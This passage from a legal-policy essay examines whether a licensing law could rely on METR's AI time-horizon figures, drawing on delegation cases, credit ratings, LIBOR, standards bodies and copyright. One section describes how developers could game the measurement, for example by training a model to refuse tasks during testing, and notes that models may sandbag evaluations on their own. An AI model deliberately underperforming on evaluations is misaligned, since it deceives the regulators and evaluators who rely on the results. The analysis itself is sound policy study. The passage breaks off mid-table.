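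Minnesota's Clean Car Rule adopted California's emission standards for new cars "as amended". Federal law lets a state use California's standards instead of the national ones only if it copies them exactly, so the state's pollution agency wanted its rule to keep up with California's changes. Car dealers sued, and the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the rule in *Minn. Auto. Dealers Ass'n v. Minn. Pollution Control Agency* (2023). It did so by adopting the agency's narrow reading that "as amended" covered only "minor housekeeping updates". For a major update, the agency would have to go through rulemaking again. In May 2023, the state supreme court declined to review the decision.

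This compromise suits California's car standards because, according to the Minnesota agency, California usually puts major changes in new sections of its code. METR's changes are harder to classify as major or minor. The March 2026 correction seems minor as an edit, but it moved Claude Opus 4.6 below a 12-hour threshold, and TH1.1 combined repairs with new tasks. If a court read "METR's current version" as covering only minor updates, someone would still have to decide whether "minor" referred to the edit or to its effect on licences.

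South Dakota's Supreme Court was much stricter. In *State v. Johnson* (1970), a man faced trial for supplying two capsules of LSD. State law did not name LSD but banned any hallucinogenic drug that federal regulations listed, and it covered later changes to the list. The court ruled that the legislature could not adopt future regulations "in futuro ad infinitum" and reversed the order that had let the prosecution go ahead. It found the delegation unlawful even though the federal official who kept the list had to hold a hearing before changing it, a step METR does not take. The court also did not limit the law to the drugs already listed when the legislature acted, as the courts in Ohio and North Dakota might have done.

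### What decides these cases

The table compares six cases in which a law referred to the latest version of an outside text.

| State and year | Text the law followed | Official review of changes | What was at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota, 1970 | Federal drug lists | None by the state | Criminal conviction | Struck down |
| New Mexico, 1996 | AMA book, "most recent edition" | None | Workers' benefits | Upheld |
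| Pennsylvania, 2017 | AMA book, "most recent edition" | None | Workers' benefits | Struck down |
| Oklahoma, 2018 | AMA book, "current edition" | None | Workers' benefits | Upheld for an edition that already existed |
| California, 2018 | International cancer classifications | None of the science | Warnings and lawsuits | Upheld |
| Minnesota, 2023 | California car standards, "as amended" | New rulemaking for major updates | Which cars manufacturers may sell | Upheld on a narrow reading |

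Courts in New Mexico and Pennsylvania reached opposite results on nearly the same words, so no list of factors can predict every case. Wording B would almost certainly fail in Pennsylvania or South Dakota but would have a good chance in New Mexico. Elsewhere, its chances would depend partly on the features of the arrangement.

It helps if the outside body writes for its own purposes. The cancer agency classifies chemicals for the whole world, and California's regulators write car standards for California. Both would continue if the borrowing state repealed its law, so they are unlikely to be writing to control people there. METR is in a similar position. But such a text may address a different question from the one lawmakers need answered. The cancer agency considers whether a substance can cause cancer, not how likely it is to do so at ordinary levels of exposure. METR's software tasks have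 the same drawback for a law about other dangers.

People affected by a law can still put pressure on a body that works for its own purposes, so the independence of its process also matters. The cancer agency's scientists work from published studies and public government data, which outsiders can check. METR keeps most of its tasks private and depends on developers for access to unreleased models. Companies also have less reason to influence its choice of tasks when no licence depends on the result, so a law that adopted METR's figures could weaken the independence that made them attractive.

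Official review of changes would probably help wording B the most, though the California case shows that it is not always essential. Review would answer Saylor's objection in *Protz*, and it allowed the Minnesota court to uphold the car rule. Alaska uses a simple form of review for the AMA's book. When a new edition appears, a state board must hold a public meeting within 90 days to choose the date on which doctors will start using it. The board controls only the timing, which might not satisfy a strict court, but workers and employers at least get a warning and a public official to complain to.

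Texas has the most detailed test. In 1997 its supreme court struck down a law that let cotton growers propose zones for eradicating the boll weevil, a beetle, and charge growers there for the work. The court set out eight questions for judging a private body's power, which Postell and May list. Four of the answers count against wording B, because no agency reviews METR's revisions, developers have no say in them, the legislature gives METR no guidelines, and METR usually both sets the test and applies it. METR's expertise and its lack of a known financial stake count in its favour. Its power would cover a narrow subject but have no time limit. The Texas court said in a later case that the weight of each factor varies, so a tally of the answers would not decide the case.

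The remaining Texas question is whether the private body can define crimes. The South Dakota case and the Ohio cochineal case of 1896 both involved criminal penalties, and in both, a revision by someone outside the legislature could have turned lawful conduct into a crime. The example clause specifies no penalty for deploying a model without a licence. A state court might accept some uncertainty about METR's future versions if the penalty were a civil fine. But if it were prison, even a court that generally allows references to the latest edition would have good reason to require a specific, dated edition.

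## What happened when rules relied on credit ratings, LIBOR and trade standards, 1975 to 2023

A law can survive every constitutional challenge and still work badly. Regulators had authority to use credit ratings, and banks and borrowers freely wrote LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, into their contracts. Both were used for decades and then failed, largely because of the incentives of the people who produced them. In two antitrust cases from the 1980s, companies used a standards body to keep a competitor's product out of the market. METR differs from these organisations in important ways, but a licensing law would remove some of those differences.

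### Credit ratings in capital rules

In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, began using credit ratings to decide how much capital brokers had to hold. A credit rating is a private company's opinion, given as a letter grade, of how likely a borrower is to repay. Brokers needed less capital for highly rated bonds if the ratings came from agencies the SEC's staff recognised, which at first were only Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Regulators of banks, insurers and money market funds also came to rely on ratings. The agencies could change their methods whenever they liked, so the rules' references to ratings were dynamic.

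From about 1970, the agencies also began charging the companies that issued bonds instead of the investors. An issuer that disliked an agency's rating could take its next bond to another agency.

A 2001 rule let US banks hold less capital against highly rated mortgage-backed securities than against most home mortgages. Banks generally had to hold capital equal to 8% of their assets, after weighting each asset for risk. Most home mortgages had a weight of 50%, so $100 of mortgages required $4 of capital. A mortgage-backed security with one of the two highest ratings had a weight of 20%, so $100 of it required $1.60. The lower requirement had a justification, since other investors would take the first losses on the mortgages, but it was safe only if the rating was accurate.

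Many ratings were badly wrong. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and eventually downgraded 83% of them. Fees were only one cause. The agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, a mistake that an agency paid by investors might have made too. But the banks that arranged these securities had versions of the agencies' models, so they could adjust a deal until it just passed.

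In early 2007, a Moody's analyst also found that a coding error had raised the model's results for some complex notes by 1.5 to 3.5 steps on the rating scale. According to a 2010 SEC report, a Moody's committee met in Europe and voted against downgrading the notes, partly because it feared for the company's reputation. The SEC did not sue because it was unsure whether its powers covered conduct in Europe.

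In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act required every federal agency to replace references to credit ratings in its rules with its own standards of creditworthiness. National banks may now buy a bond if they judge that the issuer has "adequate capacity" to pay. For mortgage-backed and similar securities, bank regulators wrote a formula that accounts for late payments on the underlying loans and how much loss other investors would absorb first. Issuers' fees no longer influence these requirements. However, two banks can judge the same bond differently, and examiners have to check their reasoning. For foreign government bonds, regulators mostly switched to another outside measure, the country risk classifications of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

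State insurance regulators had started earlier, in 2009, when they hired the investment firm PIMCO, and later BlackRock, to estimate losses on insurers' mortgage securities. The economists Bo Becker and Marcus Opp found in 2013 that these estimates outperformed ratings. But the regulators had also weakened the capital rule by making it cover only expected losses. By 2012 it required less than $4 billion for these securities, compared with about $19 billion under the old system.

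Officials still used ratings for some purposes a decade after Dodd-Frank. When the Federal Reserve offered to buy corporate bonds in the spring of 2020, it generally required companies to have been rated investment grade as of 22 March. Ford qualified even though Standard & Poor's downgraded it to junk three days later. Ratings were still the quickest way to sort thousands of companies, and the Federal Reserve used a fixed date to limit the agencies' influence.

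### LIBOR and the law that replaced it

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was supposed to show what large banks paid to borrow from each other. The British Bankers' Association, a trade group, ran it from 1986. Every working day, each bank on a panel estimated its own borrowing costs. When the panel had 16 banks, the association dropped the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other eight. Loans, mortgages and derivatives with a face value of hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on the result.

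Even with the extremes dropped, one bank could move the average. If a bank in the middle group raised its estimate by 0.08 percentage points and stayed in that group, LIBOR rose by 0.01 points. On $10 billion of three-month contracts, that was worth about $250,000. Between 2005 and 2009, traders at Barclays asked the colleagues who submitted the bank's estimates to adjust them to benefit the traders' positions. During the financial crisis, the bank also submitted low figures to avoid looking weak. In June 2012, Barclays agreed to pay US and British authorities about $450 million, and other banks later paid billions more.

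Even with closer supervision and a new administrator, banks had little evidence for their LIBOR estimates because they had mostly stopped making the kind of loan it measured. For one currency and loan length, the British regulator counted only 15 suitable transactions in 2016. METR's longest tasks have a milder form of this weakness, because METR guessed how long most of them would take a human.

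In July 2017 the regulator announced that it would stop pressing banks to submit estimates after 2021. The main dollar rates continued until 30 June 2023, and regulators allowed a formula-based version to run until September 2024 for remaining contracts. Many older contracts had no workable fallback. Some required the parties to ask banks for quotes, which banks were unlikely to give, and others used the last published LIBOR, which would have turned a variable rate into a fixed one.

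Congress dealt with these contracts in the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act of March 2022. The Act substituted a rate based on SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which is calculated from actual overnight loans backed by US government debt. These loans are safer than unsecured loans to banks, so SOFR is normally lower than LIBOR. To make up the difference, the Act added a fixed spread, equal to the median difference between the old and new rates over five years. For three-month LIBOR the spread is 0.26161 percentage points, so if three-month SOFR is 4%, the replacement rate is 4.26161%. The Act also gave people who made the switch protection from lawsuits.

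The changeover from LIBOR caused little disruption, partly because the old and new rates covered the same years, so anyone could compare them. A legislature could write a similar conversion clause for time horizons, but it would have no reliable overlap between old and new measurements for the strongest models.

### Companies that used a standards body against competitors

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a safety code for boilers, which 46 states had adopted by the time of *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). The code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971, Hydrolevel, a small company that sold a competing device with a time delay, won over an important customer.

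A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chair of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, then wrote to ASME asking whether a device with a time delay complied. ASME's staff passed the letter to the same chairman, who drafted the reply. Sent on ASME's letterhead, the reply suggested that such a device might let the water fall to a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

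The Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law by six votes to three, although the society had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The officials involved had appeared to speak for ASME, and the Court thought liability would encourage the society to police them.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association publishes and many governments adopt. Indian Head wanted the code to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. An expert panel agreed, and the proposal went to a vote of the association's members at their 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and other steel interests signed up 230 new members to vote against it and paid more than $100,000 for their fees and travel. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. When Indian Head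 appealed, the association's board found that the steel companies had got around its rules without breaking them.

Allied Tube argued that because the code usually became law, trying to influence it was lobbying, which antitrust law does not punish. The Supreme Court disagreed, seven to two. The association was a private body whose members included companies with a stake in the result, and Allied Tube had helped decide the standard by packing the meeting with voters.

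Nobody can pack a METR meeting this way, because METR has no voting members. Kinniment and colleagues are all on METR's team, and METR alone decides when to revise its method. This protects well against another Allied Tube, but it also leaves a developer with a fair complaint nowhere to appeal.

A Hydrolevel-style letter is easier to imagine. A developer could ask whether a competitor's test run counted as a reward hack, or which software METR should put around the model, and a friendly member of staff might answer by email. Today that answer would affect a research graph, but under the example clause it could decide whether a company needed a licence. METR might also be liable under the *Hydrolevel* ruling for what its staff wrote, which would give it a reason to refuse a regulatory role.

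### Who pays METR and who gives it access

METR has not accepted money from AI companies, including payment for its work. On its website, it lists donors including foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, which is stricter than its earlier policy. *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, an undated post by METR's founder, described allowing such donations if they excluded senior decision-makers and stayed below half of METR's funding.

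METR is also well funded. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asked donors for around $5 million for each main area of work in 2026. By August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months. A developer therefore could not threaten METR's budget as easily as a bond issuer could threaten a rating agency's.

But developers do give METR computing credits, which it uses to run their models. METR (2026) gave some idea of their value when it disclosed that someone had stolen a key to one developer's public models in March and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR did not notice at first, partly because its own tests use so many credits and partly because it was not paying for them. It could buy a lot of credits with $71 million, but it could get access to unreleased models only if their developers agreed.

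Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges says an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to turn down the audit. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through the research organisation RAND to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR when RAND received it. The indirect funding is weak evidence of influence, since it does not depend on a favourable result. The social ties and the free credits are more worrying, and a licensing law would make both more important.

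METR and Anthropic have since become closer. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic had provided workspace and equipment for six people. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in certain categories and decides what belongs in those categories. One of Anthropic's own conditions for an independent evaluator is that it must not depend on the company financially or operationally. A team that uses Anthropic's desks, computers and credits, and needs its permission to stay, comes close to depending on the company operationally.

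How much a company redacts can vary greatly. In the spring, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where the report said so. In November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff had worked on it at the company for over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose this, so readers at least know how much is missing.

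METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A captured evaluator would probably have left out the point about the threshold. But no licence depended on the review, so it is only modest evidence of how METR would behave if one did.

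### Whether METR has agreed to be a regulator

METR advises governments, but none of the public roles it lists gives its figures legal force. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its work with developers as informal pilots and said it had no formal auditing arrangements yet but wanted to move toward them. It now has much deeper access, and companies that signed a White House accord on superintelligence have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But METR could agree to inspect a company without agreeing that a research graph should decide who needs a licence.

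Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Cotra would rather have outside groups investigate and publish evidence. This argument is partly about a different kind of risk, since time horizons measure ability and not intentions. Still, it would be odd for a legislature to treat METR's figures as settled when a prominent METR staff member considers the wider science so immature.

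A government could instead hire evaluators on proper terms. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments license private regulators, set the results they must achieve, and require AI companies to buy their services. Clark works for Anthropic. The proposal would give evaluators a clear mandate and a steady income, but regulated companies would again pay the people who judge them. Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits to keep the private regulators honest, which could work if officials checked results often. The SEC recognized rating agencies, but they still misjudged thousands of mortgage securities. Anthropic plans to publish its own proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support and fund evaluators inside companies.

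### Training for the test and failing it on purpose

An essay from late 2025, *How to game the METR plot*, explains how a developer could raise its model's time horizon. The best models that year had horizons of one to four hours, and METR's data included only 14 tasks of that length. A published document describes these tasks, which are mostly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering. A developer could buy training examples in those subjects, and passing one or two more tasks might noticeably raise its model's horizon. The essay does not accuse anyone of doing this, since companies have commercial reasons to train the same skills.

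Under the example clause, most developers would instead want a lower figure, because it could avoid the licence. The essay gives an example of a figure that was apparently lowered by accident. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its horizon was only 59 minutes, because it failed all six tasks lasting between two and four hours. Most of those were cybersecurity contests, and the essay's guess is that Anthropic had been cautious about training its model in such a dangerous skill. A developer under a licensing law could deliberately limit training in the same way and describe it as a safety measure.

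A developer might halve a model's measured time horizon by training it to refuse a few tasks, then restoring its ability to do them after the test. According to a reader's comment under *How to game the METR plot*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% and GPT-5 about 70%, but Opus had roughly twice the time horizon. If every task counts equally, that difference of five percentage points is eight or nine tasks out of 170.

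Models may also underperform without anyone asking them to. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February warns that capable models may hold back in evaluations, and describes better automated monitors for catching this and other cheating. Monitors that read a model's reasoning may catch one that fails deliberately, but they are less likely to catch one whose developer never taught it the skill being tested. A developer could also avoid the threshold by submitting a modest model for testing and then selling it with software that made it far more capable. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, warned that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

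Companies do have one reason not to push their figures too low, since customers and investors like high ones. A company would at least face questions if it told investors it had the world's best programming model and told regulators that the same model was below the threshold.

### Corrections that would change legal duties

If wording B had been in force with a 12-hour threshold, METR's March 2026 correction would have freed Claude Opus 4.6 from the licence requirement. Competitors would have asked why METR found the error that month and whether anyone at Anthropic had pointed it out. A correction in the other direction could have stopped a company from deploying a model it had already advertised.

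METR might respond by showing corrections to developers before publishing them. It already shared its account of the security incidents with several AI companies in advance and made minor wording changes after their comments. That was reasonable for a report involving their credits and data, but early notice of a changed time horizon would be valuable to a company, and comments on wording could turn into arguments about method. METR might also release corrections once a year, which would give companies more certainty but leave known mistakes in force for months. Moody's staff faced a similar choice in 2007, when correcting the model would have meant admitting that published ratings were wrong, and they chose to leave the ratings alone. METR's record is much better, but so far it has lost very little by being honest.

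### If METR stopped publishing

METR has no obligation to publish time horizons, and it may come to prefer other work. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June says that assessing a whole company at regular intervals looks "much more promising" for risks from misaligned AI than assessing a single model when it goes on sale. The example clause depends on a single-model figure of that kind. METR has also dropped methods that stopped working. In February 2026 it called its randomised trial of AI's effect on programmers' speed unreliable, partly because some programmers would no longer take part if they might have to work without AI. A good research group should abandon a failing measure quickly, but LIBOR's users needed almost six years' notice that the rate would end.

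METR might also refuse to let a law use its figures. The rating agencies did something similar in July 2010. When Dodd-Frank ended an exemption that had protected them from certain lawsuits over ratings in a prospectus, they refused to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required some issuers of asset-backed securities to quote them, so new public offerings stalled. The day after the Act became law, the SEC's staff told Ford's finance company that it could leave the ratings out. The SEC could act this quickly because it could choose not to enforce its own rule. An agency administering the example clause could also choose not to enforce it, but that would not supply the missing figure.

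If LIBOR had vanished, lenders and borrowers would both have faced years of disputes, so both had reason to want a replacement. A missing time horizon, however, would mostly benefit developers. The clause requires a licence only for a system whose horizon "exceeds N hours, as measured", and a developer could argue that an unmeasured system does not meet that condition. Developers would then have a reason to refuse METR access before deployment, and the law might stop applying to new models without being repealed.

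A government laboratory could try to continue the series. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of tests, and at least one government unit uses it, according to the same progress report. The laboratory would still need METR's private tasks and people who could judge whether a model had cheated.

### How far METR's openness helps

METR's defenders can reply that it publishes code, much of its data and its own mistakes, which Moody's did not do in 2007. Outsiders, including Fithian and Nguyen and ErnestScribbler, have used this material to reanalyze METR's results. In the discussion of the essay *How to game the METR plot*, a reader reran part of METR's analysis without its shortest tasks and found that success fell with task length at nearly the same rate, although the essay had given a different impression. A METR employee also showed that a different curve still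 gave exponential growth. If METR quietly changed its method to help a company, one of these people might well notice.

Cotra argues that publishing evidence lets outsiders evaluate the evaluators and makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. Publication is the best protection METR has, but it does not cover the private tasks or the data on who attempted which task. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) also applies six confidentiality levels, from public to strictly internal, to METR's relationships with AI companies, its policy work and its funding. Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing every task would make training for the test much easier.

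LIBOR was fairly open too. The association published each bank's estimate daily, and in May 2008 *The Wall Street Journal* used those estimates to show that several banks were reporting suspiciously low borrowing costs. Barclays did not settle until four years later, and until then borrowers and lenders kept basing their payments on the published rate because their contracts required it. An outsider who found a serious error in a time horizon would have the same difficulty under wording B.

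## Public access and fair notice when the test is privately held, 2002 to 2026

METR publishes its method but keeps most of its tasks secret, so a licensing law based on its figures would depend partly on material that the companies bound by the law may not see. Fair notice requires that people can read the law and work out in advance whether it applies to them. American courts have mostly dealt with access to private standards in copyright cases, because the usual obstacle is a standards body that charges for its text and forbids copying.

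### Who may copy a privately written law

In 1997 Peter Veeck, who ran a non-commercial website about north Texas, wanted to post the building codes of Anna and Savoy, two towns that had adopted the Standard Building Code by name. He tried to inspect several towns' copies but could not easily find them, so he bought the code on disk for $72 from its author, the Southern Building Code Congress International. He put the text online although the licence forbade copying. Breaking these codes was a misdemeanour, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's brief to the Supreme Court, *Southern Building Code Congress International, Inc. v. Peter Veeck*. A trial court nevertheless ordered Veeck to stop and to pay damages.

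The Fifth Circuit reversed that decision. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International, Inc*, Judge Jones (2002) relied on an 1888 Supreme Court ruling that judges' opinions are "free for publication to all", and applied the same principle to enacted codes. Jones also reasoned that the text of an enacted code is a fact about the town's law that nobody can express in other words, and that copyright doesn't cover facts. The organisation kept its copyright in the code as a model code, so Veeck might have lost if he had posted it without presenting it as the law of the two towns.

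A developer could not easily use this ruling against METR, because Jones treated works that a law merely refers to differently. New York law, for example, let insurers value a wrecked car using the Red Book, a private list of car prices, and another appeals court had refused to cancel the publisher's copyright. Jones accepted that result because the Red Book was made for other purposes, whereas the organization that wrote the building code intended it to become law and urged towns to adopt it. METR's measure is more like the Red Book, since METR created it for research.

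The Supreme Court took a different approach in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), where it looked at who had written the text. Georgia claimed copyright in the notes to its official code, which a private company had drafted for a state commission. The Court ruled five to four that officials with power to make law cannot hold copyright in what they write in that role, even if the text has no legal force. It treated the commission as part of the legislature. The rule doesn't cover private authors without lawmaking power, which would normally include METR, so the decision didn't settle who owns a private standard that a law adopts. If METR argued that wording B, which refers to the current version of its method, gave it no lawmaking power, it would keep its copyright and also help the government answer a delegation challenge.

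Public.Resource.Org, the non-profit in the Georgia case, had also posted hundreds of private standards that governments had incorporated by reference. ASTM, which writes technical standards for many industries, and two other standards bodies sued it in 2013. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the posting was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. The copying was non-commercial and helped people read the law, and the standards bodies had no economic analysis showing that it had hurt their sales.

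In April 2026 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, extended this reasoning to a business. UpCodes runs a searchable database of building rules and had posted ten ASTM standards. The law referred to these standards only indirectly, because cities such as Philadelphia had adopted the International Building Code, which cites them. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), the court thought UpCodes would probably win on fair use. UpCodes sells subscriptions to extra tools, but anyone with a free account can read the standards. Bloomberg Law's *Third Circuit Lets Site Keep Building Codes Online During Suit* (2026) described the opinion as precedential, though the court decided only whether UpCodes had to remove the standards while the case continued.

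Someone could argue from the UpCodes case that a law naming a METR document also incorporates the tasks the document refers to. But fair use would not oblige METR to release tasks it had never published. It protects only people who already have a copy, such as someone who posts a leaked task.

### The argument that sales pay for standards

Standards bodies reply that someone has to pay for developing the standards. Keith Kupferschmid, head of the Copyright Alliance, warned in IPWatchdog's *As 'Pro Codes Act' is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats* (2026) of a "grave risk" that without copyright these organisations could no longer produce high-quality codes. Sales also let governments use the standards without paying to develop them.

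The evidence for serious harm is weak so far. The publisher of the Standard Building Code earned perhaps 40% of its revenue from selling model codes, but it did not show how much of that it would lose to people like Veeck. The Third Circuit said it had "no insight into what percentage of revenue" ASTM earned from standards incorporated into law. ASTM had updated nine of the ten standards since the 2018 building code, and UpCodes posted only the editions that were law, so builders who wanted current advice still had a reason to pay ASTM. But if free copies ruined sales, taxpayers or the regulated industry would have to pay instead, and an industry that paid might want more control over the text.

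METR cannot make this argument because it depends mainly on donations and gives its method away. It keeps tasks secret to protect the test's accuracy, so a government could not solve the problem by buying the rights.

### What "reasonably available" means

Federal agencies may incorporate by reference only documents that are "reasonably available" to the people affected. In *Taking Public Access to the Law Seriously*, Mendelson (2015) argues that the people affected include those a rule is meant to protect as well as the companies it binds. A family living near a gas pipeline may want to know whether the safety standard is strict enough before deciding whether to stay. In 2015, pipeline standards cost about $150 each, and the standard for infant slings cost $51.60. People who did not want to pay usually had to travel to a reading room in Washington.

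Some standards bodies now let people read incorporated standards free online, but they can usually withdraw that access. *An Updated Pro Codes Act*, a note in the Columbia Law Review, cites a mandatory standard meant to stop furniture from falling on children. A copy costs $99, though ASTM voluntarily offers a version that people can read on screen but not print. The Office of the Federal Register does not require free online access, but the European Union's highest court was more sympathetic to such access in 2024.

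Availability is an obstacle as well as price. Mendelson points out that standards bodies have stopped supplying some documents that regulations still require people to follow, and doubts that those requirements remain enforceable.

METR's published method would easily count as reasonably available because it is free, but a developer can't get the private tasks, even by paying for them. An agency could argue that the method is the rule and the tasks are only measuring equipment, just as a government can set a weight limit for lorries without publishing the design of every scale. The comparison is imperfect because two good sets of tasks, unlike two good scales, may give different results for the same system.

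Secrecy would also make it harder to comment on the rule before an agency adopted it. Mendelson cites a 1977 case in which a federal appeals court refused to enforce a rule on smoked fish, partly because the Food and Drug Administration had not disclosed the scientific data behind it. A developer could similarly argue that it cannot comment usefully on an eight-hour threshold without seeing which tasks produce an eight-hour result.

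### The Pro Codes Act

Congress has been considering a compromise for ordinary standards. Under the U.S. Senate's *Protecting and Enhancing Public Access to Codes Act of 2026* (2026), a standard incorporated into law would keep its copyright if the standards body put every incorporated part online for free. The website would need a searchable table of contents and index, or something equivalent, but could require readers to create an account. Anyone who claimed that a body had broken these conditions would have to prove it.

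The bill would let people read the law but not necessarily copy it. Jones had argued that copying matters, for example to people who want to teach their neighbours about a law or quote it in a newspaper advertisement complaining about it. The bill would still help someone who now has to pay $99 to learn what a regulation requires.

Senators introduced the bill on 19 March 2026, and the House Judiciary Committee announced a subcommittee hearing for 21 April in its notice *Protecting U.S. Leadership in Codes Development and Enhancing Public Access* (2026). The witnesses included the heads of the National Fire Protection Association and the Copyright Alliance. The House version was still in committee on 12 August, according to *119th Congress — IP Legislation Overview* (2026), a bill tracker from IPO, an association of intellectual property owners. Supporters will generally have to reintroduce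 any bill that Congress does not pass before it adjourns on 31 December (IPO, *Washington Outlook*).

The bill would do little for METR even if it passed. It covers only bodies that use the open consensus procedures federal policy prefers, and METR's research process does not use them. If METR adopted such procedures, it would have to post everything the law had incorporated to keep the bill's protection. If a court counted the tasks as part of the standard, METR would have to either post them, which would spoil the test, or risk losing its copyright.

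### Whether a developer can know that it needs a licence

People may be able to read a rule and still not know what it requires. A law is unconstitutionally vague if it fails to give a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it forbids, or if it has so few standards that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. The Supreme Court said in 1982 that business regulation may be less precise than criminal law, partly because companies can study the rules beforehand and ask the regulator what they mean. In 2008 it added that difficulty in proving a fact does not make a law vague, but "the indeterminacy of precisely what that fact is" does.

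A threshold in hours looks precise, and courts have accepted numerical limits that people cannot easily check. In 1983 the California Supreme Court upheld a limit on drivers' blood alcohol, although drivers cannot feel whether they are just under or just over it. Anyone who has drunk enough to be near the limit knows the risk. Likewise, a developer whose last model fell slightly short of the threshold would know that a better one might exceed it, and could apply for a licence as a precaution.

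METR's wide confidence intervals would probably not make the clause vague, because a court could read "as measured" to mean METR's central estimate. Delay is a more serious problem. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, and warns that there may be a "significant gap" between starting a measurement and publishing it. A developer cannot run the private tasks itself, and METR does not have to test the developer's model before deployment. Police also measure a driver's blood alcohol after the driving, but a driver can decide not to drink or can buy a breath tester.

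The clause is weakest on the choice of agent software, because METR chooses the software only after trying out the new model. METR's listed options include ReAct and Triframe, two general designs for running agents, and Claude Code and Codex, which are AI companies' own products.

Suppose a developer tests its system with one of these programs on similar tasks and gets seven hours, but METR later chooses another and gets nine. If the threshold is eight hours, the developer could still need a licence even if it measured its own set-up correctly. The clause does not specify which set-up counts, so the developer cannot be sure whether the duty applies. An agency could fix much of this by naming the software in advance, or by telling a developer in writing before deployment whether its system needs a licence.

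A court would probably not strike down the whole clause as vague, because many systems would be clearly above or below any sensible threshold. A developer close to the threshold would have a stronger case against a fine. In 1995 the federal appeals court in Washington cancelled a $25,000 fine against General Electric because the company could not have worked out with "ascertainable certainty" how the Environmental Protection Agency interpreted its own rule. A developer could make the same argument if METR had chosen the decisive software after the system went on sale.

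### New versions and past deployments

Suppose a developer deploys a system on 1 June that scores seven hours on the test, under a legal threshold of eight. On 1 July, a new version of the test puts the same system at nine hours. A law may require a licence for the developer's next system if that system exceeds the threshold under the new version, provided the developer has fair warning. Fining the developer for the 1 June deployment would be very different, because it was lawful at the time.

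The Constitution's ban on ex post facto laws forbids retroactive criminal penalties. For civil penalties, courts presume that a law does not attach new consequences to past events unless the legislature clearly says so. Regulators must also give fair notice. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's findings against two television networks for brief swearing and nudity, because the commission had tightened its policy after the broadcasts.

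The government could not avoid the ban on retroactive criminal laws by arguing that METR, not Congress, had changed the figure. In 2013 the Supreme Court considered a bank fraud case in which the sentencing guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months in prison at the time of the crime, but 70 to 87 months by the time of sentencing. The Court held that the judge could not use the harsher version, even though a commission had written the guidelines and judges did not have to follow them. METR's figure would have a stronger effect under the example clause, because it would determine whether an offence had occurred.

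Relying on a late result under an unchanged version is easier to defend than relying on a new version. If the developer deployed on 1 June without a figure and METR published a figure of nine hours on 20 June, only the evidence would have come late, and the rule would have been the same throughout. A fine could still be unfair if the developer had asked METR for a test in May and METR had been too busy to run it.

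It is less clear how the law would treat corrections. If METR discovered that a bug had produced the seven-hour result, a regulator might argue that the system had always exceeded the threshold. The developer would answer that it had relied on the published number. Courts sometimes protect people who relied on an official's statement of the law. In 1959, for example, the Supreme Court overturned convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer questions after an Ohio commission told them they had the right to refuse. METR's staff are not public officials, so a developer could not count on this defence unless the statute provided it.

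### Why METR keeps tasks secret

METR has published the instructions and solutions for only 34 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1.

| Group of tasks | Public | Private | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
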